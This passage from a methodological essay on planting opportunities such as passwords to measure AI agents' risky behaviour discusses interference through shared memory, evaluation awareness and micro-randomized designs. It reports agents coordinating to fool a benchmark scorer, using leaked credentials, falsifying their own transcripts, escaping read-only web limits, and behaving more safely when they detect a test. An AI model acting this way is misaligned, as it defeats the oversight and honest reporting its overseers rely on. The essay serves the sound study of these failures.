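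OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a general way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. They sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked.

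The agents could notice one another before anyone posted a message. Wijk and colleagues explain in their footnotes that all the agents installed software through a shared service that did not separate users' activity. An agent could see what others running in parallel were installing, and some realized from this that other agents were present. A list of possible channels therefore has to include caches, software repositories and other services that several agents use, even if nobody designed them for communication.

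Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. In the invented company, an agent working around the clock would complete one episode about every eight hours. A channel that grew this fast could reach as many agents as two workgroups contain before most of them had finished one episode. An experimenter who checked the shared stores once a week would discover the spread much too late.

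One event in the attack closely resembles the planted password. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this period. Over 90% of them quickly stopped what they were doing and joined in, although they recognized the activity was outside their task. If an experimenter had planted those credentials for one randomly chosen agent, the study would have recorded one injection and hundreds of risky actions in the control group.

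Some agents had far more influence than others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed work on. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, 9 had received an assignment that could be traced to this coordinator. That share would be about 360 of all 1,200 agents, though a sample of 30 leaves wide uncertainty.

Such a hub can make an experiment much less precise, as a rough calculation shows. Here d is the average number of units whose outcomes share an influence with a given unit's outcome. If an injected opportunity had changed what the coordinator did, all 360 agents would share that influence, so d would be at least 360 × 360 / 1,200 = 108, and n/d would be at most about 11. In the worst case, an experiment on 1,200 agents could then be little more informative than one on 11 independent units.

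#### Altered records

Interference can also damage the records used to count uptake. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They developed a technique that made a transcript show a different action from the one the agent had taken, and shared it on the board. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such alterations in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had been reset.

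A 7% error rate matters more if the errors are related to uptake, and an agent that takes a forbidden opportunity has more reason to alter its transcript than one that does not. With 1,000 encounters and 20 true uptakes, losing 7% of the records at random would hide only one or two uptakes. If all 20 uptakes were among the 70 altered transcripts, the study could report an uptake rate of zero. A record the agents cannot reach, such as a log on the server where the planted password works, would guard against this.

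Contamination of records can also differ between experimental groups. Suppose that only agents in heavily injected workgroups learn from one another how to hide uptake. Recorded uptake would then fall as the injection rate rose, and the experimenter could mistake concealment for the effect of warnings.

#### How far the incident generalizes

These numbers do not measure the leakage rate in ordinary deployments. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and some had budgets large enough to run for many days. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and an impossible task gives an agent a strong reason to search for workarounds. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate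 that possibility. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and warn that the analysis agents made errors and may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was.

Agents stuck on impossible tasks were the most likely to find the board, so exposure to other agents' messages depended on the task. In a coding deployment, too, a struggling agent will probably search more files and read more old notes than one whose task is going well. It may also be more likely to take a shortcut. Simply comparing agents that read a note with agents that did not would therefore mix the effect of the note with the effect of being stuck.

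### Traces on the public web

Agents with internet access can reach one another even if they share nothing inside the company. Clark summarizes an investigation that found 18,000 posts by agents on an obscure German wiki. The agents said they came from OpenAI, which has since acknowledged the incident. They were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that this lasted about two months.

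Outside researchers soon found more such places. A second article in Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on a list of known sites to find traces outside the company.

Agents can leave public traces just by searching. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case involving BrowseComp, which The Decoder describes as a test of how well AI models find hard-to-locate information on the web. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page from each search query, even when they sell nothing that matches. An agent that searched such a shop for part of a BrowseComp question left behind a public page with its search terms in the address. Later agents working on the same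 question came across these pages, and one correctly concluded that other agents had searched for the same puzzle.

The pages did not necessarily contain answers, but they could show how an earlier agent had broken down the problem or what it had guessed. More pages accumulate each time somebody runs the test. In an injection study, an agent might search the web for an unusual server name that appears beside a planted password. The resulting page, which would remain even if the company deleted its own logs, could lead another agent to the same planted material months later or suggest that the material belongs to a test.

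#### Why 0.87% against 0.24% does not measure leakage

A comparison in the same BrowseComp results could be read as an estimate of how much agents help one another to cheat. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports unintended solutions on 0.87% of the test's 1,266 problems (11 cases) when several agents worked together and 0.24% (3 cases) when one agent worked alone.

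In two of the 11 cases, The Decoder reports, the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. In the other nine, the answers were already available on public websites. The 11 cases were therefore not 11 instances of one agent using another's trace. A group of agents also uses more computation and runs more searches than a single agent, so it has more chances to find leaked answers even if its members never influence one another.

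The two counts are not directly comparable either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports in its change log that an improved detector flagged 11 cases in the multi-agent results. For the single agent, it lists only 3 *additional* cases that the original detector had missed, and Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. The counts are also small enough to be uncertain. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

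The gap nearly disappears for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic's model card lists 11 multi-agent cases (0.87%) and 9 additional single-agent cases (0.71%). To isolate leakage, an experimenter would have to give every group the same number of agents and the same computing budget, then randomize which groups could see pages created by earlier searches.

### Warnings, recipes and examples

The channel determines which agents can read a trace, but whether uptake rises or falls depends on what the trace contains. A *warning* advises against the action or identifies the opportunity as a trap. A *recipe* makes the action easier, for instance by giving the password or its location. An *example* records what another agent did, perhaps with the result. One message can contain all three.

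Warnings should lower uptake, as in the invented company, where they reduce it from 2% to 0.5%. But this effect can be limited in practice. Twenty-four of the mathematics agents objected to the cheating, some on the public board, but did not stop it. Clark notes that the agents could not remove false proofs and that nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. Several objectors also sent the organizers technical descriptions of the weakness. If a similar description were in a shared file, agents that read it would learn how to exploit the weakness as well as being warned about it.

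A warning can also lower uptake without making agents more cautious. In the OpenAI incident, some agents told newcomers not to look at an improperly obtained answer to their task. Wijk and colleagues explain that these agents feared the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript contained the answer, which would spoil that agent's chance to cheat successfully later. An experimenter who counted only how many agents looked at the answer would have seen an improvement.

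Recipes increase uptake because they save the reader the effort of discovering the opportunity, and they may let an agent act on one it would never have found. For example, the transcript-altering technique spread to about 7% of the agents in the investigators' dataset after its developers put it into a form that others could use. A recipe containing a working password also breaks the rule that uptake in the control group is zero.

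An agent that reads about an earlier agent's actions becomes more likely to do the same. Some of the mathematics agents saw false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. They learned from the accepted files both how to cheat and that cheating went unpunished. A record of an agent that found a password, reported it and finished its task could make later agents less likely to cheat.

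Memory software can determine whether an encounter reaches other agents as an example to imitate or as a warning. The system that Wang and colleagues propose can extract patterns to imitate from successful episodes and warnings from failed ones. If an agent uses a planted password and completes its assigned task, software that classifies episodes only by task success would treat the whole episode, including the password use, as something to imitate. If the agent uses the password but fails the task, the software might produce a warning instead. The direction of the bias could therefore depend on how hard the assigned tasks are.

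Whether an encounter reaches another agent also depends on how readily that agent believes the notes it reads. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted sources, one of which lied at a set rate. As Anthropic raised that rate, the routing accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. If two models differ this much in how they treat other agents' reports, the same shared store could change their uptake by different amounts, and a comparison between them would partly measure how readily each model believes notes.

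Agents that read the same text may change together. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from context might be correlated across instances. One persuasive example in a company-wide file could raise uptake in all 40 workgroups at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Opposing effects can hide each other. Take the invented company at a 5% injection rate, with about 50 injections per round, 29 to agents with a clean store and 21 to agents whose store already holds a trace. Suppose 14 of the traces are warnings, which lower uptake to 0.5%, and 7 are recipes, which raise it to 5%. The expected number of uptakes among the 21 agents is

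14 × 0.005 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.42,

which is exactly 2%, the same rate as with a clean store. A comparison of agents with and without traces would show no difference, although every trace has changed its reader's probability of uptake. If a new model version wrote more recipes and fewer warnings, the measured rate would rise even if its first-encounter uptake were still 2%.

Notes can also change the number of encounters. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 injected agents came across their opportunity and 12 took it. If warnings led half of those 600 to avoid the file, and the remaining 300 still took the opportunity 2% of the time, there would be 6 uptakes. Uptake per injection would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, while uptake per encounter would stay at 2%. A recipe that gave the file's location could raise uptake per injection by leading more agents to the file, even if they were no more likely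 to misuse what they found.

An experimenter can separate these effects by writing the notes and randomly assigning each workgroup a warning, a recipe, an example or an unrelated note of similar length. Differences in uptake between the workgroups would then estimate the effect of each kind of content, provided the agents do not copy the notes into a store that other workgroups can read.

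## Can memory reveal the experiment to the agents?

A note about one planted password can change what later agents do with that password. Notes about several may together show that somebody is planting passwords. An agent that concludes this may behave differently toward every password it finds, including real ones that employees exposed by accident.

These two kinds of knowledge need different remedies. If an agent's memory says "the password in the backup script is a trap", the experimenter can put a new password in another file. The entry doesn't apply to that password, so uptake should return to roughly what it was at the first encounter. But the entry "someone keeps leaving test passwords in this codebase" applies to the new password too. If agents in the control group can read that entry, it may also change how often they take risky actions that arise naturally.

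Agents can learn about an experiment without encountering any planted object. They might find a planning document in a shared folder, or the injection software's code. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experimental model that regularly searched its own repository for the script that graded it.

General knowledge about testing may also change a model's behavior without leaving a sign in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how researchers design evaluations. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning that they might be in a test. The models learned this through training, so the result doesn't show that notes in a memory store would have the same effect.

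### What happens when a model remembers earlier tests

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) provides the most direct evidence on memory. The researchers gave 17 language models harmful requests under eight conditions. One set of requests was StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts. The researchers wrapped these prompts in a role-play story meant to keep the model from refusing, and collected 42,568 responses to them.

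They recorded two rates. The safety rate is the share of responses that were safe. The recognition rate is the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning explicitly acknowledged an evaluation. Another language model labeled the reasoning, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 95% of 400 test cases. The table gives averages for eight large models because the smaller ones hardly changed their behavior.

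| Condition | What the model received | Recognition | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic description of its role | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | The same, plus background on how poor safety results could harm a model's future | 8% | 28% |
| 3 | A statement that an evaluation was under way, with its topics, purpose and consequences | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | The background from condition 2, plus an instruction to consider whether it was being evaluated | 22% | 36% |
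| 5 | Condition 4, plus five ordinary user queries in memory | 25% | 36% |
| 6 | Condition 4, plus the five most recent test queries in memory | 55% | 64% |
| 7 | Condition 5, plus a false statement that no evaluation was taking place | 8% | 26% |
| 8 | Condition 6, plus the same false statement | 10% | 50% |

The main comparison is between conditions 4, 5 and 6. Five test queries in memory raised recognition from 22% to 55% and safety from 36% to 64%. Five ordinary queries, such as how to bake a cake without eggs, left both rates nearly unchanged. The effect therefore came from what the memory contained rather than from having one. The five test queries had about as much effect as openly announcing the evaluation, as condition 3 did.

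Results varied widely between models. Mistral Large's safety rate rose from 6% to 92%, and its recognition rate from 13% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the evaluation in 92% of cases with test queries in memory, up from 55%, but its safety rate rose only from 2% to 7%. It often reasoned that it should refuse, then complied.

Recognition may not explain the whole change. Llama 3.3 70B never mentioned an evaluation in condition 4 or 6, yet its safety rate rose from 5% to 23%. Across all eight models, recognition was almost equal in conditions 7 and 8, at 8% and 10%, but safety was 26% and 50%. The models may have recognized the test without writing it down, or five harmful requests in a row may have made them more cautious, whoever had sent them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the ordinary queries were both harmless and unrelated to testing. Adding a condition with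 five harmful requests from real users would help.

The same ambiguity would arise in an injection study. An agent that remembers five stray passwords might suspect a test or might have learned to be careful with passwords. Either would make measured uptake lower than it would be without the experiment. More realistic passwords would reduce only the suspicion, while planting fewer of them would reduce both effects.

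The effect was much weaker on a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Averaged over 17 models, remembered test queries raised recognition from 28% to 31% and safety from 64% to 71%. Fan and colleagues suggest that many of these requests were so plainly harmful that the models refused them without considering whether they were in a test. Other requests were ambiguous, such as one for an investment strategy, and some models already had high recognition rates before the researchers added memories. The large effect on StrongREJECT therefore does not show how often memory exposes tests in general.

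#### How far this applies to working agents

The models in this study are from the generation of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, which newer systems have since replaced. The task was also quite different from an agent's work. A harmful request inside a strange story looks suspicious by itself, whereas a planted password sits among ordinary files while the agent does a real job.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. In every condition with memory, the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the model was being evaluated and a description of what a poor result could lead to. Even without any memories, that instruction raised recognition from 8% to 22%. The study did not test memory without the instruction, so it shows that models can use remembered tests when prompted to look for them, but not how often an agent would notice the pattern while fixing a bug.

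Nobody appears to have repeated the memory condition with current agents. Newer work on memory shows why such a study would need careful controls. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared sessions with and without memory in six frontier models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, the agent later skipped confirmation and verification on simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests led agents to weaken correct tests that caught broken safeguards.

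Here, memories of harmless work made agents less safe. Comparing agents with and without memory could therefore combine two opposing effects, since remembered tests could make agents more careful while remembered shortcuts make them less careful. To isolate the effect of remembered tests, an experimenter would give all agents the same ordinary notes and randomly vary only how many earlier test encounters are recorded among them.

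*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that such a study could adapt. For each prompt, the same model responds once with memory and once without. The researchers attribute a violation to memory when the response with memory is unsafe, the response without it is safe, and they can trace the unsafe content to something the model retrieved. A study of remembered tests would also have to count the reverse case, in which only the response without memory is unsafe.

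It would also need many repetitions. If uptake is 2% both with and without memory, one run of each will show uptake only in the memory run about 2% of the time (0.02 × 0.98) by chance.

### How quickly remembered encounters add up

A calculation shows how much information a few notes could contain. Suppose an agent initially puts the odds that someone is planting passwords at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Suppose also that coming across a stray password is three times as likely if someone is planting them as it is otherwise. This number, 3, is the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' rule, each remembered encounter multiplies the odds by 3, so after k encounters the probability is

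3^k / (3^k + 99).

| Remembered encounters | Odds | Probability that someone is planting passwords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

An agent without memory starts every episode with odds of 1 to 99 that it is being tested, so the probability it assigns to a test stays near 3% each time it finds a password. An agent that remembers earlier passwords may think a test is the more likely explanation by the fifth one, even if that password looks as realistic as the first.

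Language models don't necessarily update their beliefs in this way. The formula also treats each encounter as independent evidence, but seeing the same password twenty times in an agent's home directory would be little more evidence than seeing it once. Five different passwords with the same unusual format would be stronger evidence than the formula implies, because such a match rarely happens by accident.

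#### The injection rate counts twice

The likelihood ratio depends on the injection rate. Suppose agents naturally encounter a stray password in 1.5% of episodes. If the experimenter injects passwords into 5% of episodes and agents encounter 60% of them, the experiment adds 3 percentage points. Encounters then occur in about 4.5% of episodes, three times the natural rate, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3.

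At a 20% injection rate, encounters occur in about 13.5% of episodes and the ratio is 9, so three remembered encounters raise the probability to 88%. At a 1% rate, the ratio is 1.4, and five encounters raise the probability to about 5% at most. A higher injection rate therefore gives agents more encounters to remember and makes each one stronger evidence.

Episodes without a password are evidence against an experiment. With a likelihood ratio of 3, each one multiplies the odds of an experiment by about 0.97 (95.5% divided by 98.5%). An agent that remembered a full week of 20 episodes, only one of them with a password, would put the probability of an experiment at about 1.7%, compared with 3% if it remembered only the password. Memory software that stores unusual events and discards routine ones would omit most of the episodes without a password, so its notes could make an experiment seem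 more likely than the full record would.

Retrieval can strengthen the selection, because an agent that finds a password will tend to retrieve earlier notes about passwords. The agent may then see five encounters side by side, even if they were scattered among hundreds of uneventful episodes.

### How the randomization unit affects what agents remember

The randomization unit determines how encounters are distributed among agents. The invented company described earlier has 40 workgroups of 25 agents, and each agent completes 20 episodes a week. Under each design, the experimenter makes about 1,000 injections a week. For simplicity, we assume that every injection is a different password and that the agent always encounters it and writes a note. When the unit is an agent or a workgroup, every episode inside a selected unit receives a password.

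| Unit | Share selected | Notes in an agent's private memory after one week | Notes in a workgroup's shared store after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.1% of steps | about 1 | about 25 |
| Episode | 5% of episodes | about 1 | about 25 |
| Agent instance | 5% of agents | 20 for 50 agents, none for 950 | about 25 on average |
| Workgroup | 2 of 40 workgroups | 20 for 50 agents, none for 950 | 500 in 2 stores, none in 38 |

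If episodes are randomized and each agent's memory is private, an agent needs about five weeks to collect five encounters, the number that gave a 71% probability in the earlier calculation. If the whole workgroup shares a memory store, five encounters accumulate in about a fifth of a week. Randomizing by episode may therefore keep a four-week study reasonably well hidden from agents with private notes, but expose it on the first or second day if they share notes.

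Randomizing whole workgroups keeps this evidence from most agents, because those in the 38 groups without injections have no planted passwords to write about. But the agents in the two selected groups could find five passwords before any of them had finished a second episode. Almost all the data would then come from agents with strong evidence of an experiment.

The experimenter can reduce this problem by planting fewer opportunities inside each selected unit. For example, a study could randomize workgroups but place only one password in each selected group, which would leave one note in the group's store. This makes the sample much smaller. At two first encounters a week, the study would need almost ten years to reach the 1,000 required to expect 20 uptakes at a rate of 2%.

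Economists face a similar choice in audit studies of hiring, in which they send employers applications from invented candidates. In a paired design, each employer receives two applications that match except for one trait, such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because both candidates face the same employer. But an employer who sees two nearly identical applications may realize they are part of a study, and the two candidates also compete for the same interview. Sending one application to each employer reduces both problems but requires more employers. A memory store shared by agents creates the same risk of detection as sending both applications to one employer, because it brings together encounters that would look unremarkable on their own.

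### Does recognizing a test make agents safer?

Most of the evidence suggests that agents' uptake falls when they recognize an experiment, but there are exceptions. The rate measured in a study that agents noticed is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on their uptake without the study.

Fan and colleagues tried to establish cause and effect by beginning each model's reasoning with a statement that the user seemed to be testing its safety. The average safety rate across the 17 models rose by 33 percentage points, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to over 95%. But the inserted text ended with "So I should", so it may have nudged the models toward refusing as well as informing them about a test.

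In other studies, researchers edited the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn reports that covert behavior increased when he and his colleagues removed passages about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect on benchmark behavior in openly available reasoning models. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct.

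In tests closer to opportunity injection, *AutoHoney* found that awareness of being tested typically suppressed scheming in production codebases, but in some cases models recognized the test and took the honeypot anyway. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* reports that Gemini models were more likely to scheme when they assumed that researchers were testing their ability to scheme or expected them to protect themselves. In the simulated scenarios, Gemini also tended to play along when it judged a situation to be fictional.

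The agent's beliefs about the test therefore matter. An agent that thinks "they want to see whether I misuse passwords" will probably leave the password alone, but one that thinks "this is a hacking exercise" might use it. If that second belief enters a shared store, the experiment will have created a new risk, because agents could treat a real exposed password as part of the exercise and do real damage.

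Recognition can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each take 2% of opportunities when they suspect nothing and 0.5% when they recognize a test. If the first recognizes 10% of the opportunities as tests and the second recognizes 50%, their measured uptake rates will be 1.85% and 1.25%. The first model will seem about 50% riskier, although the two respond identically in each situation.

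A new version of one model can produce the same distortion. Hobbhahn describes a training run in which an early checkpoint mentioned evaluation in 2% of cases and a later one in 20.6%. If a company updated its agents halfway through a study, uptake might drop because the agents more often suspected a test, rather than because they had become more cautious with passwords in general.

### Can researchers tell whether agents have noticed?

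Researchers most often check whether a model recognizes a test by searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rate of spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the rate at which the models identified an evaluation when researchers asked them afterward rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

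An experimenter who monitored only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was much less suspicious. But asking a model whether it was in a test may make it consider the possibility for the first time.

#### The dispute over pairwise tests

This problem came up in a public exchange about Google DeepMind's honeypots, in which Gemini models rarely mentioned being tested. A commenter on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* pointed out that AISI had found much higher awareness of testing in similar sabotage evaluations. AISI had checked this with a pairwise test, in which a model is given one transcript from an evaluation and one from real use and must identify which is which. The commenter asked whether Google DeepMind had tried this test.

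The authors replied that they had not, and that they would expect higher numbers if they did. They argued that the result would be an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because a model can spot an evaluation much more easily when told that one of two transcripts is one. They also gave two likely reasons for the difference in spontaneous remarks. The first was that AISI had adapted outside codebases to resemble Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind used its own internal code directly. The second was that Claude models are more aware of evaluations than Gemini models. They did not present an experiment to separate these explanations.

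The odds calculation helps explain why both methods are useful. Suppose one transcript's features are three times as likely in an evaluation as in real use, and the other's are equally likely in both. In a pairwise test, the model knows that exactly one transcript is an evaluation, so it starts from even odds and should choose correctly 75% of the time. An agent that sees the same features during its work, starting from odds of 1 to 99 that it is being evaluated, should put the probability of an evaluation at only about 3%. The pairwise test measures how much evidence is available to the model, while spontaneous remarks are an imperfect measure of how often that evidence makes it suspicious.

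Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used pairwise tests to find where such evidence comes from. They took tasks from AISI's use of the coding agent Claude Code and reran them in a simulated environment. The models could hardly distinguish the simulated transcripts from the real ones. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time. When the simulated task instead offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models identified the evaluation more often. Their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

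Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from an artificial environment from awareness that comes from an unusual task. Opportunity injection largely avoids both, because the agent does real work in its real environment and the experimenter adds only one object. But memory adds a third source of awareness, because it can show how often such objects appear. Even if every planted password is indistinguishable from a real one in pairwise comparisons of single transcripts, a workgroup's memory store could contain notes about 25 of them, and those comparisons would not reveal the problem. To check for this, the experimenter could show a model the memory stores of two workgroups, one with injections and one without, and ask which belongs to an experiment.

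Ideally, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it recognizes an evaluation, without asking it questions or relying on its written reasoning. To test methods that attempt this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods to the model's activity before it produced the sign, and none reliably found the cases the sign marked.

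Even the sign hardly worked on agent tasks. When its instructions stated outright that this was an evaluation, the model produced the sign in only 6.3% of cases on AgentHarm and 0.4% on a benchmark of agentic misalignment, but almost every time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. An experimenter who injects opportunities into agents' work therefore cannot dependably identify the individual encounters in which an agent suspected a test and remove them from the analysis.

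## What is gained and lost by randomizing each step?

Since an experimenter cannot reliably identify which encounters made an agent suspicious, the design has to limit how much earlier encounters affect later ones. The single step is the smallest randomization unit that might do this.

Software between the agent and its tools runs the procedure. At each step, it checks whether an opportunity could plausibly and safely appear there, which makes the step eligible. For example, a planted password could appear in a configuration file that a tool returns, but not in the time of day. If the step is eligible, the software randomly decides, with a known probability, whether to add the opportunity to the tool's output. It then records the step's eligibility, the probability, the random decision and the context just before that decision in a log that the agent cannot access. The context might include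 the step number, the kind of task and the number of opportunities the agent has already received.

This procedure doesn't suit opportunities that the assigned task itself supplies, as in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, because there is nothing to add or withhold at step 30.

### The model from mobile health

Researchers who design health apps have used repeated draws of this kind for about a decade. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, proposed randomizing each participant again at every moment when the app might intervene. Their example, HeartSteps, can suggest a short walk five times a day for 42 days, which gives 210 draws per person. Researchers can then compare each person's steps after a suggestion with the same person's steps at times without one. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect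 a small effect if they were available half the time.

The method can work with even fewer people. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of review exercise on 25 psychotherapy students, randomizing each student a median of 7 times. One exercise raised students' ratings of its usefulness by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale, though students rated only 91 of 171 practice sessions.

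Randomizing each step has similar advantages for opportunity injection. The invented company has 1,000,000 draws a week. At a rate of 0.001 per step, these produce about 1,000 injections, or about 20 at each of the 50 positions in an episode, so the study covers agents both when they first open a codebase and when they are rushing to finish.

The precision of the uptake estimate depends on the 1,000 injections rather than the million draws, because the 999,000 steps without an injection have zero uptake by construction. With 20 uptakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, even if all the encounters are independent.

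Comparisons within an episode are more useful for other outcomes, such as how many tool errors an agent makes in the next ten steps, because both sides of the comparison share the same task and codebase. They could also help compare versions of an opportunity, such as a password in plain view and a hidden one. But this requires at least two injections in the same episode, and the agent's response to the second password may then depend on the first.

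### Availability and weights

HeartSteps never sends a suggestion to somebody who is driving. Klasnja and colleagues call such a person unavailable, record this in the data and estimate the effect only over moments when people are available. An experimenter might likewise exclude every step in which an agent is changing a live customer database. The resulting uptake rate would not cover those steps, where a risky action could do the most damage.

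The experimenter has to decide whether a step is eligible before the draw. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, a software fault kept some review prompts from appearing, and the researchers marked those sessions as unavailable. Because the fault affected only certain versions of the exercise, they were removing sessions after the draw, partly according to which version had been drawn. This is safe only if the fault was unrelated to how students would have responded. The researchers also ran the analysis with every session counted as available. If injection software sometimes fails to insert a password, the experimenter should likewise keep those draws in the main analysis and record the failure separately.

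The draw probability need not be the same at every step, provided the analysis corrects for it. For an eligible step t, let A_t be 1 if the draw adds an opportunity and 0 if it does not, let p_t be the probability of adding one, and let Y_t be the outcome in a fixed window after the draw. The simplest weighted estimator averages the following quantity over all eligible steps:

A_t × Y_t / p_t − (1 − A_t) × Y_t / (1 − p_t).

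Rarer assignments get more weight, as in Aronow and Samii's method. For uptake, the second term is zero if only the password planted at step t counts.

Suppose agents are already handling login settings in 100,000 of the million steps, and the experimenter injects there at a rate of 0.005. This gives 500 injections, of which the agents take 4%, or 20. In the other 900,000 steps the rate is 0.001, and the agents take 1% of 900 injections, or 9. The raw uptake rate is 29/1,400, about 2.1%. The weighted estimate is

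(20/0.005 + 9/0.001) / 1,000,000 = 1.3%,

which is the correct average over all eligible steps.

*Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more precise version that combines the weights with a regression. It was tested on 1,000 simulated trials in which the chance of treatment depended on a condition that also changed the treatment's effect. When the condition mattered most, the new method's estimates averaged −0.20, which matched the true average effect, while those from two common regression methods averaged −0.10. The 95% confidence intervals from those two methods contained the true effect only 78% and 57% of the time. Klasnja and colleagues had suggested regressions of the same general type a year earlier.

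Very low probabilities make any weighted estimate sensitive to single events. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) lists small samples with unbalanced randomization and changing availability as a difficulty in these trials. At a constant rate of 0.001, each uptake is weighted to represent 1,000 eligible steps, so one more or one fewer uptake changes the company's weekly estimate by 0.1 percentage points.

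### The excursion effect

A micro-randomized trial estimates what happens when the experimenter departs from the schedule at a single moment. In notation, let Y_t(history, 1) be the outcome if the participant goes through the trial as usual until t and then receives the treatment, and Y_t(history, 0) the outcome if the treatment is withheld at t. The *causal excursion effect* is

E[Y_t(history, 1) − Y_t(history, 0) | available at t],

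where E is the average over participants and over the histories that the trial itself produces.

The effect therefore depends on how often the trial treats people. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) compares sending a message every other day with sending four a day. At four a day, participants may grow weary and ignore the messages, so one more could have almost no effect. Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers to always report the treatment schedule with the estimate.

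This average is reasonable for an app that will keep sending messages. An injection study, however, is usually meant to estimate how often agents take an opportunity the first time they encounter one. The average approaches that rate only when few agents have encountered an earlier opportunity by the time of the draw.

An agent's own past encounters are part of its history here, so they change what the estimate means without making it wrong. Other agents' encounters can make it wrong. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person and do not cover social networks. Boruvka and colleagues note that for an app with a social media component, outcomes may have to be defined by the treatments of everyone in a person's network. In the invented company, that network is the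 workgroup, so there are 40 independent histories, however many steps each contains. Boruvka and colleagues apply a small-sample correction to trials with 50 or fewer participants.

Lin and Qian's method handles yes-or-no outcomes and several versions of a treatment, both of which an injection study needs. But it measures effects as the logarithm of a ratio whose denominator is the outcome under no treatment. For uptake, that denominator is zero, so the ratio is undefined and an experimenter would have to use differences or compare two versions of the opportunity directly.

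### An encounter lasts longer than its step

A planted password stays in context, so an agent may use it long after it was planted, and a one-step outcome window would miss that use. A longer window would record it, but could also attribute it to an intervening step where the random draw planted nothing. The experimenter can prevent this by making every planted password unique, so that each use can be traced to the step that planted it.

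The HeartSteps team chose a 30-minute window as a compromise, because people might not have time to act within 5 or 15 minutes, while an hour would include too much unrelated walking. With agents, effects may take a long time to appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared much later.

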